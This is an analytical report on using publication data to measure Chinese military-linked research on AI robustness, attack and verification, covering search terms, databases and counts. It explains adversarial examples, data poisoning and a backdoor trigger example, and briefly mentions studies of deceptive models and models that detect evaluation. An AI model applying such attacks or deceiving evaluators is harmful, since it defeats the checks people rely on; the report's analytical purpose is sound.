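# Measuring Chinese military-linked research on AI robustness and security through publication data

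## What is being counted, and why analysts count it

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is building artificial intelligence into its weapons, sensors and command systems. The PLA does not publish its test results, so analysts outside China cannot use them to judge whether that AI works reliably. But its researchers do publish papers, as do the companies and universities that work with them. Analysts collect the records of those papers in bulk, pick out the ones about making AI reliable, attacking it or verifying it, and count them by year, topic and institution. This is a form of bibliometrics, the study of research through counts of papers, authors, affiliations and citations.

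The PLA calls the AI-driven stage of its modernization "intelligentization" (智能化). In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it means to fight that way and deliberately keeps the term's definition vague. Chinese strategists and defense academics, meanwhile, have published thousands of commentaries, think-tank reports and journal articles. An earlier CSET study argues for using such writing rather than speeches and plans, because high-level strategy is a poor guide to how AI development goes in practice, and skeptics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as empty rhetoric. Officers, engineers and academics who work with the technology every day are closer to that practice. Analysts still use this approach: *The People's Liberation Army's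 Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), written for the research institute RAND, reviews more than 100 articles from 16 PLA-related journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers.

### Robustness, attack and verification

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, degraded or deliberately manipulated. In an introduction to the subject, CSET describes an image classifier that has learned to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white photographs. It will probably cope with color photographs of cats and dogs, but it cannot correctly label a fish, because its training contained no fish. Engineers call such an input "out of distribution". A military example is a ship-recognition system trained on clear daylight images that must then identify ships through smoke or sea spray, or ships with a hull type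 missing from its training images. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so its engineers have little combat data for training systems to handle such conditions.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a turreted building at Georgetown. A common image classifier, which had no label for universities, labeled the original a "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. The attack then changed the image in small steps. Each step shifted every pixel in the direction that raised the score for a chosen wrong label, while keeping it within a fixed distance of its original value. The altered image looked the same to a human, but the classifier labeled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Similar attacks also work on physical objects.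 In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed that a small sticker on the road could make a Tesla swerve.

The danger is that a weapon or sensor will mistake a target for something else, or an innocent object for a target. An attacker can cause these errors without touching the machine. In Lohn's example, an adversary could guess at a spy drone's recognition model, or steal it from the company that designs the drone, and work out the deception at leisure.

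In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns errors. If enough pictures of dogs are labeled "cat", the classifier will confuse the two. A backdoor causes errors only when a chosen feature is present. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of tanks with a small yellow square on the turret to the training set, each labeled "truck". The finished model recognizes ordinary tanks but calls any tank with a yellow square a truck. An acceptance test on ordinary pictures would not reveal the problem, which makes backdoors especially difficult for a military buyer. Developers also often start from public data or public models, which an attacker can tamper with long before a defense contractor downloads them.

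Verification means testing or mathematically proving that a system behaves correctly under stated conditions. Healy Hall serves again. A tester could generate ten thousand slightly altered copies of the photograph and check that the classifier still answers "castle" each time. A proof would cover every possible copy within a limit ε on how far any one pixel may change:

for every image x′ with max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x)

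Here x is the original photograph, xᵢ the value of its i-th pixel, and f the classifier. The guarantee applies only when no pixel changes by more than ε, so it does not cover fog, a sticker or a new camera angle, which change many pixels by more than that. CSET treats this work as part of robustness research and includes the restriction in its description, which refers to tools to show that a system will work under a given set of assumptions. For weapons, the assumptions are the difficult part. Chinese defense authors whom Bresnick read make this point, writing that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every scenario it might meet.

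A published attack on a recognition model does not by itself demonstrate a weakness in a missile that uses the model, because the model is only one part of the weapon. Lohn notes that a car whose camera misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit may still brake because its radar detects crossing traffic or the driver steps in.

The other complication is that the PLA can use attack research both to protect its own AI and to defeat an enemy's. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), a commentary on what the PLA calls "counter-AI warfare", PLA writers sort the enemy's weak points into data, algorithms and computing power, and a 2024 study by PLA researchers lists data pollution, backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks among the techniques to use. In an exercise at the Zhurihe training grounds in Inner Mongolia, one side used a cruder method,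 filling the range with decoy guns and false unit signatures, and the other side's AI-assisted targeting fired on false targets. Decoy guns are not adversarial examples in the technical sense, since they would fool a person too, but they serve the same purpose. The mathematics in a paper on fooling infrared ship recognition would look the same whether the team wanted to harden Chinese sensors or blind American ones.

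### One Chinese term for safety and security

English-speaking analysts easily miss that the Chinese phrase 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) covers both AI safety, meaning the avoidance of harm from AI, and AI security, meaning the protection of AI from attack. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), distinguishes the two with a formula from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm that a system does to its environment and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. For example, writes Zhao, who teaches at Wuhan University, a car's perception system can cause an accident through its own limits, with no attacker involved, or fail because somebody poisoned its data. Chinese engineers call both 安全 risks. Zhao argues that they know the difference but have to infer it from context each time, so it never becomes established in titles, keywords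 and indexes. He proposes using 安保 for security in new technical writing and leaving the names of laws and standards unchanged.

Bibliometric searches rely on titles, keywords and indexes. A search for 人工智能安全 returns work on accidents, hacking and the regulation of chatbots, because 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security". English translations can hide this mixture by using only one of the two words. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security". TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, the English version of a document from a Chinese standards body, uses "safety" in its title but "security" in its list of principles. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* uses both. An analyst who reads only English titles could report a boom in Chinese AI safety research, or in AI security research, from the same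 papers.

Robustness includes both safety and security problems, which Zhao distinguishes. Researchers often use the same methods to study a sensor that fails in fog, which is a safety problem, and one that fails because of an enemy's paint scheme, which is a security problem.

### Who writes the papers

The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Since April 2024, the PLA has had four services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and Rocket Force) and four arms (the Aerospace Force, Cyberspace Force, Information Support Force and Joint Logistics Support Force), as Mulvaney's *The PLA's New Information Support Force* explains. The same reorganization dissolved the Strategic Support Force, whose name still appears on older papers.

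Academies and universities matter most for publication data. The Academy of Military Sciences is the PLA's own research academy. According to CCAS, an Indian think tank, a reform merged six institutes into it, including one for systems engineering and one for defense technology innovation. The Jamestown Foundation's table of PLA academic institutions lists the National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) first, then colleges of the individual services, such as the Army Engineering University. The Central Military Commission, which is above all of these, has its own Science and Technology Commission. It promotes cooperation with civilian researchers and gives high-level guidance on defense research, development, testing and evaluation, according to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the American National Defense University.

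The names of these institutions change. In May 2025 China's defense ministry announced three new academies, each formed from existing ones (China Youth Daily's *China to establish 3 new military academies* names the parent schools). One of them, the Information Support Force Engineering University in Wuhan, combines parts of NUDT and the Army Engineering University, according to Margin Research's *The PLA Goes Back to School* (2025). A laboratory affected by that merger may have signed its papers "NUDT" in 2024 and used another name in 2026. A count that doesn't link the two names would show one institution shrinking and a new one appearing. Defense companies, defense-oriented universities and civilian bodies with documented defense work are outside the PLA itself, and every count has to state which of them it includes.

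### What a record contains

Analysts usually start from database records of papers and rarely from the full text. An invented example is a 2023 article in a Chinese journal about recognizing ships in infrared images under adversarial attack. Its record would hold the title, abstract, keywords, journal and year. It would also name two authors and give an affiliation for each, say a naval academy and a civilian university, and it might include a research grant number. The record would list the works the article cites, and the database would add later papers that cite it.

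Analysts identify a paper's topic from its title and abstract, and use its affiliations to connect it to the military. Grants offer hints about who wanted the work. Citations give a rough measure of influence. Analysts also use them to sort papers into research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the group. CSET used these clusters to locate robustness research on its map of science.

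Authors supply their own affiliations, and Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, accepted these without checking whether an author held a second post elsewhere. Some of the articles that Bresnick collected listed no affiliation. Murdick and colleagues counted papers with at least one author in the security forces and left out academic work that those forces only paid for, so they would not count the invented article if the naval academy had funded it but written none of it. They also counted a document as a scholarly paper only if it appeared in a preprint archive or one of CSET's databases and cited other papers. That rule excludes essays in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, where much of the debate about counter-AI warfare takes place.

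Some work never produces a record. Murdick and colleagues write that the research arms of the security forces have "some unknown mix of openly discussed and undisclosed projects". Outsiders cannot tell what fraction of this work is public, or whether that fraction is the same for a sensitive subject like missile guidance as for a harmless one like medical imaging.

### Three claims, in rising order of difficulty

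People draw three different kinds of conclusion from these data, and arguments about Chinese military AI often slide from one to another without notice.

The most modest claim is about volume, for example that Chinese military-linked institutions published a certain number of papers on adversarial examples in a given year. To support it, an analyst needs a definition of the topic, a set of databases and a list of institutions. Other analysts can disagree with any of these choices and redo the count with their own. The claim covers only the open literature.

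A claim about priorities, such as that the PLA cares a great deal or very little about robustness, goes further and needs more than a raw count. Two hundred robustness papers would be a large share of a thousand AI papers but a tiny share of fifty thousand, so the analyst needs to calculate the share and compare it with the same share in other countries or among Chinese civilians. Even a high share has other possible causes. Researchers may study adversarial examples because journals favor the topic, or because the experiments require only public image data and a modest computer. Murdick and colleagues also caution that a paper by a PLA author need not reflect the official position of the author's organization. Evidence about what the PLA spends money on would help. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, from February 2026, draws on such evidence in the PLA's requests for proposals, which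 describe what it wants to buy.

The most ambitious claim is that the PLA trusts, or distrusts, its fielded AI, meaning the AI in equipment that units use rather than in prototypes or published methods. Supporting it takes all the evidence required for a claim about priorities, plus evidence that ties the papers to particular equipment, such as test reports, rules about when operators may rely on a system, or accounts of how it performed in exercises. The researchers who write the papers may not have this information. Bresnick warns that many lack access to sensitive programs, that even PLA authors may not know the latest developments or have permission to discuss them, and that open criticism of the PLA can damage a career.

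Publication counts also have a logical problem that better access would not solve. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first. Many papers on adversarial attacks are to be expected whether PLA engineers are worried about their sensors or well on the way to fixing them. Few papers could mean neglect, satisfaction or secrecy. The PLA itself may also have little evidence for judging its systems. Analysts quoted by Euronews (2026) in June noted that China's AI-assisted weapons have not been tested in a real conflict and depend on combat simulations.

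### The order of work

A mapping exercise takes its steps in a set order, because an error at one step passes into all the later ones.

1. Decide which papers are about robustness, security or verification, and check the filter for precision (the share of selected papers that truly belong) and recall (the share of all papers that belong which the filter selected).
2. Choose the databases. Most PLA papers are in Chinese, which makes China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language journals, theses and proceedings, hard to do without.
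3. Decide which institutions are military-linked, and on what evidence.
4. Count the papers and measure growth against that of AI research in general.
5. Read a sample in full, to find out what the authors actually did.
6. Ask what the counts and the sample show about the PLA's priorities.
7. Ask separately whether they show anything about its confidence in fielded AI, and settle which conclusions the evidence will bear.

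## Deciding which papers are about robustness, security or verification

An article about recognizing ships in infrared images under adversarial attack clearly counts. It is harder to classify a paper in which a team trains a network to recognize ships, tests it on hazy images, and ends the abstract with 具有较好的鲁棒性, "has good robustness". Chinese engineering abstracts often end with this stock phrase, whether or not the researchers tested anything unusual. Counting every paper that contains it would classify much of the literature on object recognition as robustness research. But counting only papers that use the words "adversarial example" would leave out the tests on hazy images, even though haze can defeat a missile's seeker just as a painted pattern can.

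The analyst needs a written rule before any search. One workable rule is to include a paper if its main contribution concerns how an AI system behaves on unusual, degraded or manipulated inputs, how to attack such a system, or how to test or prove its behavior. A passing claim of robustness is not enough. Attack papers count whether their purpose is defensive or offensive. Two readers who apply the rule to the same hundred abstracts will still disagree about some of them, and that disagreement limits how exact any later step can be.

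Nobody can read a million abstracts, so analysts filter the records automatically and check the filter on samples.

### Keywords, citation clusters and classifiers

A keyword search selects every paper whose title, abstract or keyword field contains a given phrase. Anyone can repeat the search and see why it selected a particular paper. Precision is high for a distinctive phrase such as "adversarial example" and poor for a common word such as "verification", which also brings in papers on checking a person's identity by face or voice. Recall is reduced because researchers use different words for the same thing. A search for "adversarial examples" misses papers that use only terms such as "evasion attacks" or "recognition in sea clutter". Adding search terms raises recall but usually lowers precision.

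Citation clusters group papers by their citation links, regardless of vocabulary. The analyst chooses the clusters that concern the topic and counts every paper in them. This captures papers with unfamiliar wording as long as they cite the same work as the rest. But errors can affect many papers at once, because every off-topic paper in a chosen cluster is counted and any robustness paper in an excluded cluster, such as one about radar, is left out. Papers whose reference lists are missing from the database are also hard to place because they have few citation links, which matters for Chinese-language journals.

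To build a trained classifier, people label hundreds or thousands of papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a machine-learning model learns to predict the label from the title and abstract. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data tools on science and technology, uses one to count AI safety research. A classifier can respond to combinations of words that nobody would think to list. It also gives each paper a score, so the analyst can trade precision against recall by moving the cutoff. But it is hard to see why a given paper passed, and when the topic is rare, even a small rate of false positives can mean that many of the selected papers are irrelevant.

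Robustness papers make up perhaps 3 in every 1,000 AI papers, based on the CSET figures discussed below. In a set of 100,000 AI papers, that would be 300 relevant ones. A classifier that caught 90 percent of those and wrongly accepted only 1 percent of the others would select 270 relevant papers and about 1,000 irrelevant ones, for a precision of 21 percent. To reach 90 percent precision at the same recall, it would have to accept no more than about 3 in 10,000 of the irrelevant papers. Developers can build classifiers that precise, but one that performs well on English abstracts from computer-science conferences may do much worse on abstracts from a Chinese ordnance journal, because those are out-of-distribution inputs.

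### From a keyword list to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used keywords, citation clusters and a good deal of reading to find research on robustness, interpretability (making a model's inner workings understandable) and reward learning (having a system infer its goal from people instead of having engineers specify it). They used the same procedure for all three areas. The clusters came from CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers from a merged collection of databases.

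Toner and Acharya drew up a list of search terms from three overviews of AI safety and the papers they cite. The overviews were a post by researchers at DeepMind, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, and a 2018 literature review. The robustness terms were "adversarial learning", "adversarial example", "machine learning security", "safe exploration", "safety margin", "error correction", "graceful degradation" and three spellings of "failsafe". They left out "distributional shift", which means a mismatch between training conditions and use, because researchers in many areas of machine learning use the term. This kept out unrelated papers but made the search more likely to miss work on problems such as sensors failing in fog.

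They then kept every cluster in which at least 5 percent of papers contained a term from the list and at least half the papers were about AI. This produced 42 clusters, many of which did not belong because the 5 percent threshold was so low. Toner and Acharya therefore read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each cluster: the ten most cited, the ten with the most citation links inside the cluster, and up to ten review papers. They removed clusters on spelling correction, visual navigation and electronic health records. The spelling cluster had probably been included because its papers used the term "error correction".

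For each of the thirteen remaining clusters, Toner and Acharya read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers and estimated what share was relevant. They dropped any cluster below 40 percent, which left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. A cutoff of 30 or 50 percent would have kept the same eight, because the five rejected clusters, all candidates for interpretability, scored between 12 and 28 percent and the rest scored at least 56. Some of the scores are uncertain. Toner and Acharya give one reward-learning cluster 81 percent in the main text and 56 percent in an appendix, though their robustness figures agree in both places.

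Using clusters clearly improved recall. The keyword list does not include "poisoning", "backdoor" or "verification", but it led to one cluster that mixes adversarial examples with poisoning and backdoors, and another that is mostly about testing and verifying machine-learning systems.

The requirement that half of a cluster's papers be about AI excluded some relevant work. Toner and Acharya came across a cluster on long-term AI risk that they thought highly relevant, but it failed this test, so they described it separately in an appendix. A cluster on infrared target recognition or radar jamming could fail the same test, since much of that literature is about optics, signal processing and materials. Nobody would have noticed its absence, because the overviews behind the keyword list were not about weapons or military sensors.

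### How many of the papers are relevant

Toner and Acharya report each relevance estimate with a margin of plus or minus 10 percentage points. The table shows what that margin means for the three robustness clusters, with the last two columns calculated from their figures.

| Main content of the cluster | Papers | Judged relevant | Implied relevant papers | Range at ±10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
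| Creating and defending against adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 | 3,789 to 4,406 |
| Adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors, some AI for cybersecurity | 967 | 82% | 793 | 696 to 890 |
| Testing and verifying machine-learning systems, some adversarial examples | 781 | 79% | 617 | 539 to 695 |
| All three | 6,154 | 92% | 5,640 | 5,024 to 5,991 |

The full range applies only if all three estimates err in the same direction by the whole margin, so it is too pessimistic. It also treats the margin as fixed, when the uncertainty of a sampled share depends on the share itself:

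margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of sampled papers judged relevant and n is the number sampled. The margin of error is widest at p = 0.5, so keeping it to at most ten percentage points takes about 96 papers, or slightly fewer from a small cluster. If Toner and Acharya chose their sample sizes this way, the same formula gives a margin of about 4 points for the largest cluster and about 8 for each of the others. Treating these errors as independent gives a margin of about 200 papers on the total of 5,640.

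The precision of this selection is good, but precision is easier to measure than recall. Toner and Acharya sampled only papers with English titles and abstracts, so the relevance of any purely Chinese records in the clusters is unmeasured. They also warn that many other relevant papers probably lie in clusters that didn't meet their criteria, though the number is unknown. CSET's map held nearly 2,000 clusters in which most papers concerned AI, with over 1.9 million papers in total. If 1 in every 1,000 of the papers outside the robustness clusters were also about robustness, the selection would have missed about 1,900, and its recall would be 75 percent. Ruling out a rate that high with 95 percent confidence would require reading about 3,000 randomly chosen papers from the rest and finding none relevant. Few projects have time for this, so published counts usually come with an estimate of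 precision but not of recall.

CSET regroups the papers in its map as new ones arrive, and a major update in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya had published, dissolved the clusters they had used. They list the closest match to each cluster in the new version. A later analyst can repeat their procedure on the live map but won't get the same 6,154 papers.

### What the clusters show about China

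The three robustness clusters held almost no papers before 2014. They began to grow slowly around 2015, after two papers by Szegedy, Goodfellow and others had introduced adversarial examples, and grew steeply from around 2017. Between 2018 and 2020 both American and Chinese output rose fast, but American papers were still clearly more numerous. Chinese researchers lagged much further behind in interpretability, so their interest in robustness did not just reflect a general interest in AI safety.

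These trends cover whole countries, and Toner and Acharya did not separate military-linked authors from the rest. Seven in ten of the papers in the three clusters are in the one on adversarial examples. Toner and Acharya suggest that the prestige of that topic may have drawn effort away from related problems, so the Chinese trend may partly reflect academic fashion.

As an informal check, Toner and Acharya translated their keywords into Chinese and looked for further clusters with a high proportion of the translated terms, but found none. They attribute this to Chinese researchers either publishing this work in English or citing enough English-language research for their Chinese papers to fall in the same clusters. That is plausible for academic machine learning, but the check is less reassuring about military work because it could only detect whole clusters. A hundred Chinese papers on hardening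 ship recognition, spread over clusters on infrared imaging, radar and guidance, would leave each cluster far below 5 percent. CSET's collection included CNKI, but the check would have missed papers in journals that CNKI lacks.

### Concordia AI's count of frontier safety papers

The most quoted running count of Chinese AI safety papers comes from Concordia AI, which its staff member Ng describes in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. For the Spring 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia collected preprints and papers released between April 2023 and May 2024 that had a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. It kept only research on "frontier" AI, by which it means mainly large general-purpose models, plus narrower models in dangerous fields such as bioengineering.

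Concordia found an average of 6 such papers a month over seven months of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the following six, or roughly 130 in all. It sorted them by research direction, including alignment (making a model behave as humans intend), robustness, and several kinds of monitoring. The robustness papers include work by researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI on backdoor attacks against agents that shop online or use software tools, and work by a Tsinghua University group and the company RealAI on image-based attacks against Google's Bard and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Concordia's miscellaneous monitoring category also includes work on trojans, another name for backdoors, so an analyst who used only the robustness category could miss some of the backdoor research.

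Concordia identifies key research groups by their "anchor authors", the last two or three names on each paper, reasoning that these people probably guided the work. A group counts as key if at least one of its researchers was an anchor author on three or more of the papers. This rule doesn't affect which papers enter the dataset. It gave 11 key groups, mostly in universities, with some in private companies and state-backed laboratories. The October 2023 edition listed 13. Concordia removed five for having too few relevant papers, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, and it attributes the decline to a much higher bar for inclusion. The number of papers more than doubled while the number of key groups fell, so the group count can't be used to measure growth.

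A 2025 edition followed and is listed in the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. The current edition, by Wagner, Lindblad, Ng and Tse, covers July 2025 to June 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, announced it on July 14, 2026, along with an interactive website. According to *Nathan Goes to China*, a later episode of the same podcast, Concordia's database shows 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* attributes roughly one paper in ten to the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab.

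The podcast calls this a more than tenfold rise from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023, but Concordia's own 2024 figures give a higher starting point. The increase is eight- to tenfold from 6 papers a month, and three- to fourfold from nearly 15 a month, the level of early 2024. All of these increases are steep, but anyone quoting a multiple should state the starting month.

### Why that count misses most military work

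In 2024 Concordia excluded lethal autonomous weapons from the report to concentrate on non-military risks. It also left out most of AI security, such as protecting a model's data or the files that store the model, but kept attacks on the robustness of frontier models.

The restriction to frontier models probably removes more military papers than the weapons exclusion does. A laboratory that hardens an infrared ship recognizer against decoys typically works on a small network trained for one task, and a missile has no room for the hardware that runs a large language model. The restriction would remove a paper on that work even without the weapons exclusion. Concordia acknowledges that its rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models, and accepts this to keep the dataset clearly defined. That is sensible, since its purpose is to follow research on the risks of the most capable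 systems.

The frontier restriction evidently still applies, since The Cognitive Revolution and ChinaTalk both describe the 2026 database as a collection of Chinese frontier safety papers. Neither mentions whether the weapons exclusion remains. The papers the podcast highlights are about self-replicating models, deception and models that detect when they are being evaluated. Of these, *When Alignment Fails* (2025) comes closest to military hardware, as it studies adversarial attacks on models that control robots from images and language. Anyone who wants to cite the 2026 figure as strictly non-military can check the inclusion rules that Concordia publishes with its database.

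Concordia lists no exclusions based on an author's employer, so a paper from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology on tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules could qualify. For military-linked institutions, the database would then show only the small part of their work that resembles civilian research on chatbots. A rise from 15 papers a month to 50 is therefore not evidence that the PLA has increased its research on the robustness of its sensors, and a low PLA share in the database would not be evidence that it neglects that research.

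Toner and Acharya's clusters have no limit on model size, but they too are weakest on applied papers about sensors. An analyst interested in the PLA therefore has to search for those papers directly, and mostly in Chinese.

### How Chinese terms mislead a search

The Chinese word 对抗 (*duikang*) means to confront or oppose. Chinese machine-learning researchers use it to translate "adversarial", so an adversarial example is 对抗样本. It also appears in 生成对抗网络, "generative adversarial network" (GAN), a method that trains two networks against each other, usually to produce realistic images. Most GAN papers are not about attacks. Chinese military engineers use 对抗 for countermeasures, as in 电子对抗 (electronic countermeasures, the jamming and deception of radars and radios), 光电对抗 (electro-optical countermeasures) and 水声对抗 (underwater acoustic countermeasures).

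A search for 对抗 alone returns all of these together. The mixture is worst in records from defense institutions, which matter most here, because those institutions publish heavily on jamming. A search across the whole record will also match every article in the aerospace electronic warfare journal 《航天电子对抗》, including one on antenna design, because the journal's title contains 对抗. Restricting the search to title, abstract and keywords avoids this.

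Longer phrases help but can also be ambiguous. In machine learning, 对抗训练 means adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples so that it resists them. In PLA usage, the same phrase can mean force-on-force training between units. 智能博弈对抗 usually refers to AI that plays wargames, though it looks like a term for attacks on AI.

Analysts often exclude any record that mentions GANs, but this removes relevant papers, because researchers frequently use a GAN to make adversarial examples and their abstracts contain both terms. Excluding the shorter string 生成对抗 is worse. Chinese is written without spaces, so that string also matches 生成对抗样本 ("to generate adversarial examples"), and the filter would delete the papers the analyst wants. It is safer to remove the full phrases for GAN, 生成对抗网络 and 生成式对抗网络, from the text and then search what is left.

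Some relevant papers don't use the usual academic terms. Engineers who work on radar and missile seekers write 抗干扰 (resistance to interference or jamming) for what a computer scientist would call robustness (鲁棒性). If a seeker relies on a neural network, a paper on its 抗干扰 performance against flares meets the definition even if it never mentions 鲁棒性. Similarly, military testers write about 试验鉴定 (test and evaluation) where academics would write about verification.

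The table gives a starting list. Nobody has measured its precision or recall, so each row is a proposal to test. "AI term" means that the record must also contain a word such as 深度学习 (deep learning), 神经网络 (neural network), 机器学习 (machine learning) or 智能 (intelligent).

| Topic | Chinese terms | English terms | Restrictions and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 对抗样本, 对抗攻击, 对抗扰动, 对抗补丁 | adversarial example, attack, perturbation, patch; evasion attack | Keep records that also mention GANs |
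| Adversarial training | 对抗训练, 对抗学习 | adversarial training, adversarial learning | Require 攻击 (attack) or 鲁棒 (robust); strip GAN phrases; drop force-on-force exercises |
| General robustness | 鲁棒性, 稳健性, 健壮性 | robustness | AI term, and match in title or keywords only; drop 鲁棒控制 (robust control) |
| Unusual inputs | 分布外, 分布偏移, 域偏移 | out-of-distribution, distribution shift, domain shift | AI term |
| Interference and decoys | 抗干扰 | anti-jamming, counter-countermeasures | AI term; drop papers purely on communications links |
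| Data poisoning | 数据投毒, 投毒攻击, 中毒攻击, 数据污染 | data poisoning, poisoning attack | AI term; 污染 also means environmental pollution |
| Backdoors | 后门攻击, 模型后门, 神经网络木马 | backdoor attack, neural trojan | AI term; drop ordinary malware |
| Verification | 形式化验证, 鲁棒性验证, 可验证鲁棒性 | formal verification, certified robustness | AI term; never 验证 alone, since abstracts say that experiments "verify" a method |
| Military testing | 试验鉴定, 测试评估 | test and evaluation | AI term; read every title |
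| Safety and security in general | 人工智能安全, 算法安全, 模型安全 | AI safety, AI security | Read every abstract and assign it by hand |

Some rows will return mostly irrelevant papers, and the general robustness row is the most likely to do so. Reading a hundred random hits from each row shows which ones need narrowing. Recording which row admitted each paper also lets a reader who would exclude 抗干扰 subtract those papers from the count.

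Measuring recall requires a set of papers known to be relevant before the search begins. One source is the reference list of a Chinese survey article on attacks against target recognition. If it cites 50 relevant Chinese papers and the search finds 40, recall on that set is 80 percent, and the ten missing papers supply search terms for the next version. This estimate will be too high, because survey authors tend to collect papers that share their terminology. Checking every title published by one naval or air force laboratory gives a second set and a harder test.

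## Choosing databases when most PLA papers are in Chinese

Search terms help only if the database contains the papers. Most work by China's armed forces appears in Chinese-language journals that the big international databases barely cover. In a 2021 brief, Murdick and colleagues measure how much an analyst misses by leaving those journals out.

### What CSET counted in 2021

Murdick and colleagues counted papers from 2010 to 2019 by authors in the PLA, the Ministry of Public Security (the national police) and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. They dropped the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, because they found only 21 CNKI papers from January 2005 to June 2020 by its staff.

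They searched a collection that CSET had merged from CNKI, Web of Science, Dimensions (a commercial database from Digital Science) and Microsoft Academic Graph (a free index that Microsoft has since shut down). They used only CNKI's journal collection, so the count leaves out theses, which CNKI keeps in separate databases. The count also leaves out work that the forces only funded.

The brief identified AI papers using a list of AI keywords in Chinese and English. A single match in the title, abstract or full text was enough, according to a later CSET supplement. The brief identified AI research clusters by combining the keywords with a trained classifier, and counted a cluster as AI-relevant if at least 25 percent of its papers matched a keyword or were classified as AI.

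| Papers by security forces, 2010–2019 | In CNKI | Elsewhere | Share elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 597,753 | 118,131 | 17% |
| AI | 51,602 | 3,734 | 7% |

For comparison, *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites Chinese statistics for 2023, when Chinese-language science journals published about 997,300 articles and Chinese researchers published about 728,700 in Science Citation Index journals, which are mostly in English. By these figures, the international share for the whole country was around 42 percent. The years and definitions differ from CSET's, but the security forces clearly publish a far larger share of their work at home than Chinese scientists in general do.

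The forces' AI output grew by about 18 percent, or 1,116 papers, a year between 2017 and 2019, while their output on all subjects fell by about 3 percent a year. PLA authors contributed to 94 percent of the forces' AI papers in CNKI, the police to 5 percent and the armed police to 3 percent. These shares overlap because some papers were joint. About 12 percent of the AI papers had authors in hospitals or other medical bodies, so "PLA AI research" includes a good deal of medicine.

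Murdick and colleagues narrowed the set to 13,093 papers in AI-relevant clusters. Of these, 5,503 were on computer vision, 546 on robotics, and 383 on natural language processing. The other 6,661 were in a mixed category that ranged from path planning to intrusion detection. Air Force authors were most active in a cluster on the mathematics of combining conflicting evidence, often for recognizing targets, where they wrote 106 papers. Navy authors worked on separating radar signals from clutter. The Rocket Force concentrated on missile guidance, and in 2020 it ran a $1.1 million competition for image-recognition software that would work in cluttered scenes.

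Recognition in clutter falls under robustness as defined here, but the brief has no robustness category. A paper on hardening a missile seeker against flares could be in computer vision, in the mixed category, or in neither, since about 73 percent of the security forces' AI papers in CNKI lay outside the clusters that Murdick and colleagues sorted by topic. They also did not assess quality, so a derivative exercise by a master's student counts the same as a new method.

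### What an English-only count would have missed

An analyst who had used only the international databases would have found 3,734 of 55,336 AI papers, or about one in fifteen.

That figure depends on the keyword filter, which looks broad and includes terms for what researchers called AI before deep learning. East View's *China Research Spotlight AI*, from CNKI's American distributor, counts roughly 211,000 AI articles in CNKI by all authors from 1983 to 2021. CSET's figure would mean that security forces alone wrote a quarter of these in ten years, which is hard to believe, so CSET's definition must be much wider than East View's. CSET also acknowledges in *Identifying AI Research* that it had not directly tested how well a Chinese keyword search picks out AI papers. But even if half of the Chinese papers were false matches and all the English ones were genuine, the international databases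 would still hold only 13 percent of the total.

The English papers give a fair idea of which subjects the forces work on. Of the 1,690 AI-relevant clusters with security-force papers in CNKI, all but one also had English papers by these authors, and the English papers covered another 742 clusters. But the 3,734 English papers were spread over more than 2,400 clusters, about one and a half per cluster. An analyst could have used them to list the subjects but not to tell which ones the PLA worked on most.

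Without CNKI, some organizations would not have appeared at all. In the supplement, which runs to 2020, CSET searched for AI papers by the Strategic Support Force and the Equipment Development Department, which it describes as key drivers of the PLA's AI work. It found a small number in CNKI and none elsewhere.

### Whether robustness is an exception

Robustness papers plausibly appear mostly in English, even when PLA researchers write them. The field developed around English-language conferences, and Toner and Acharya found no further clusters when they checked with Chinese keywords. The language of publication also varies by subject. Murdick and colleagues found that 48 percent of the security forces' language-processing clusters showed up only through the English papers.

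The share of papers published in Chinese also varies by institution. The Seven Sons of National Defense, the seven defense-oriented universities under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, shifted in 2018 to having slightly more AI papers outside CNKI (3,802) than in it (3,781), according to CSET. PLA-run universities have also published more AI work in English since 2017.

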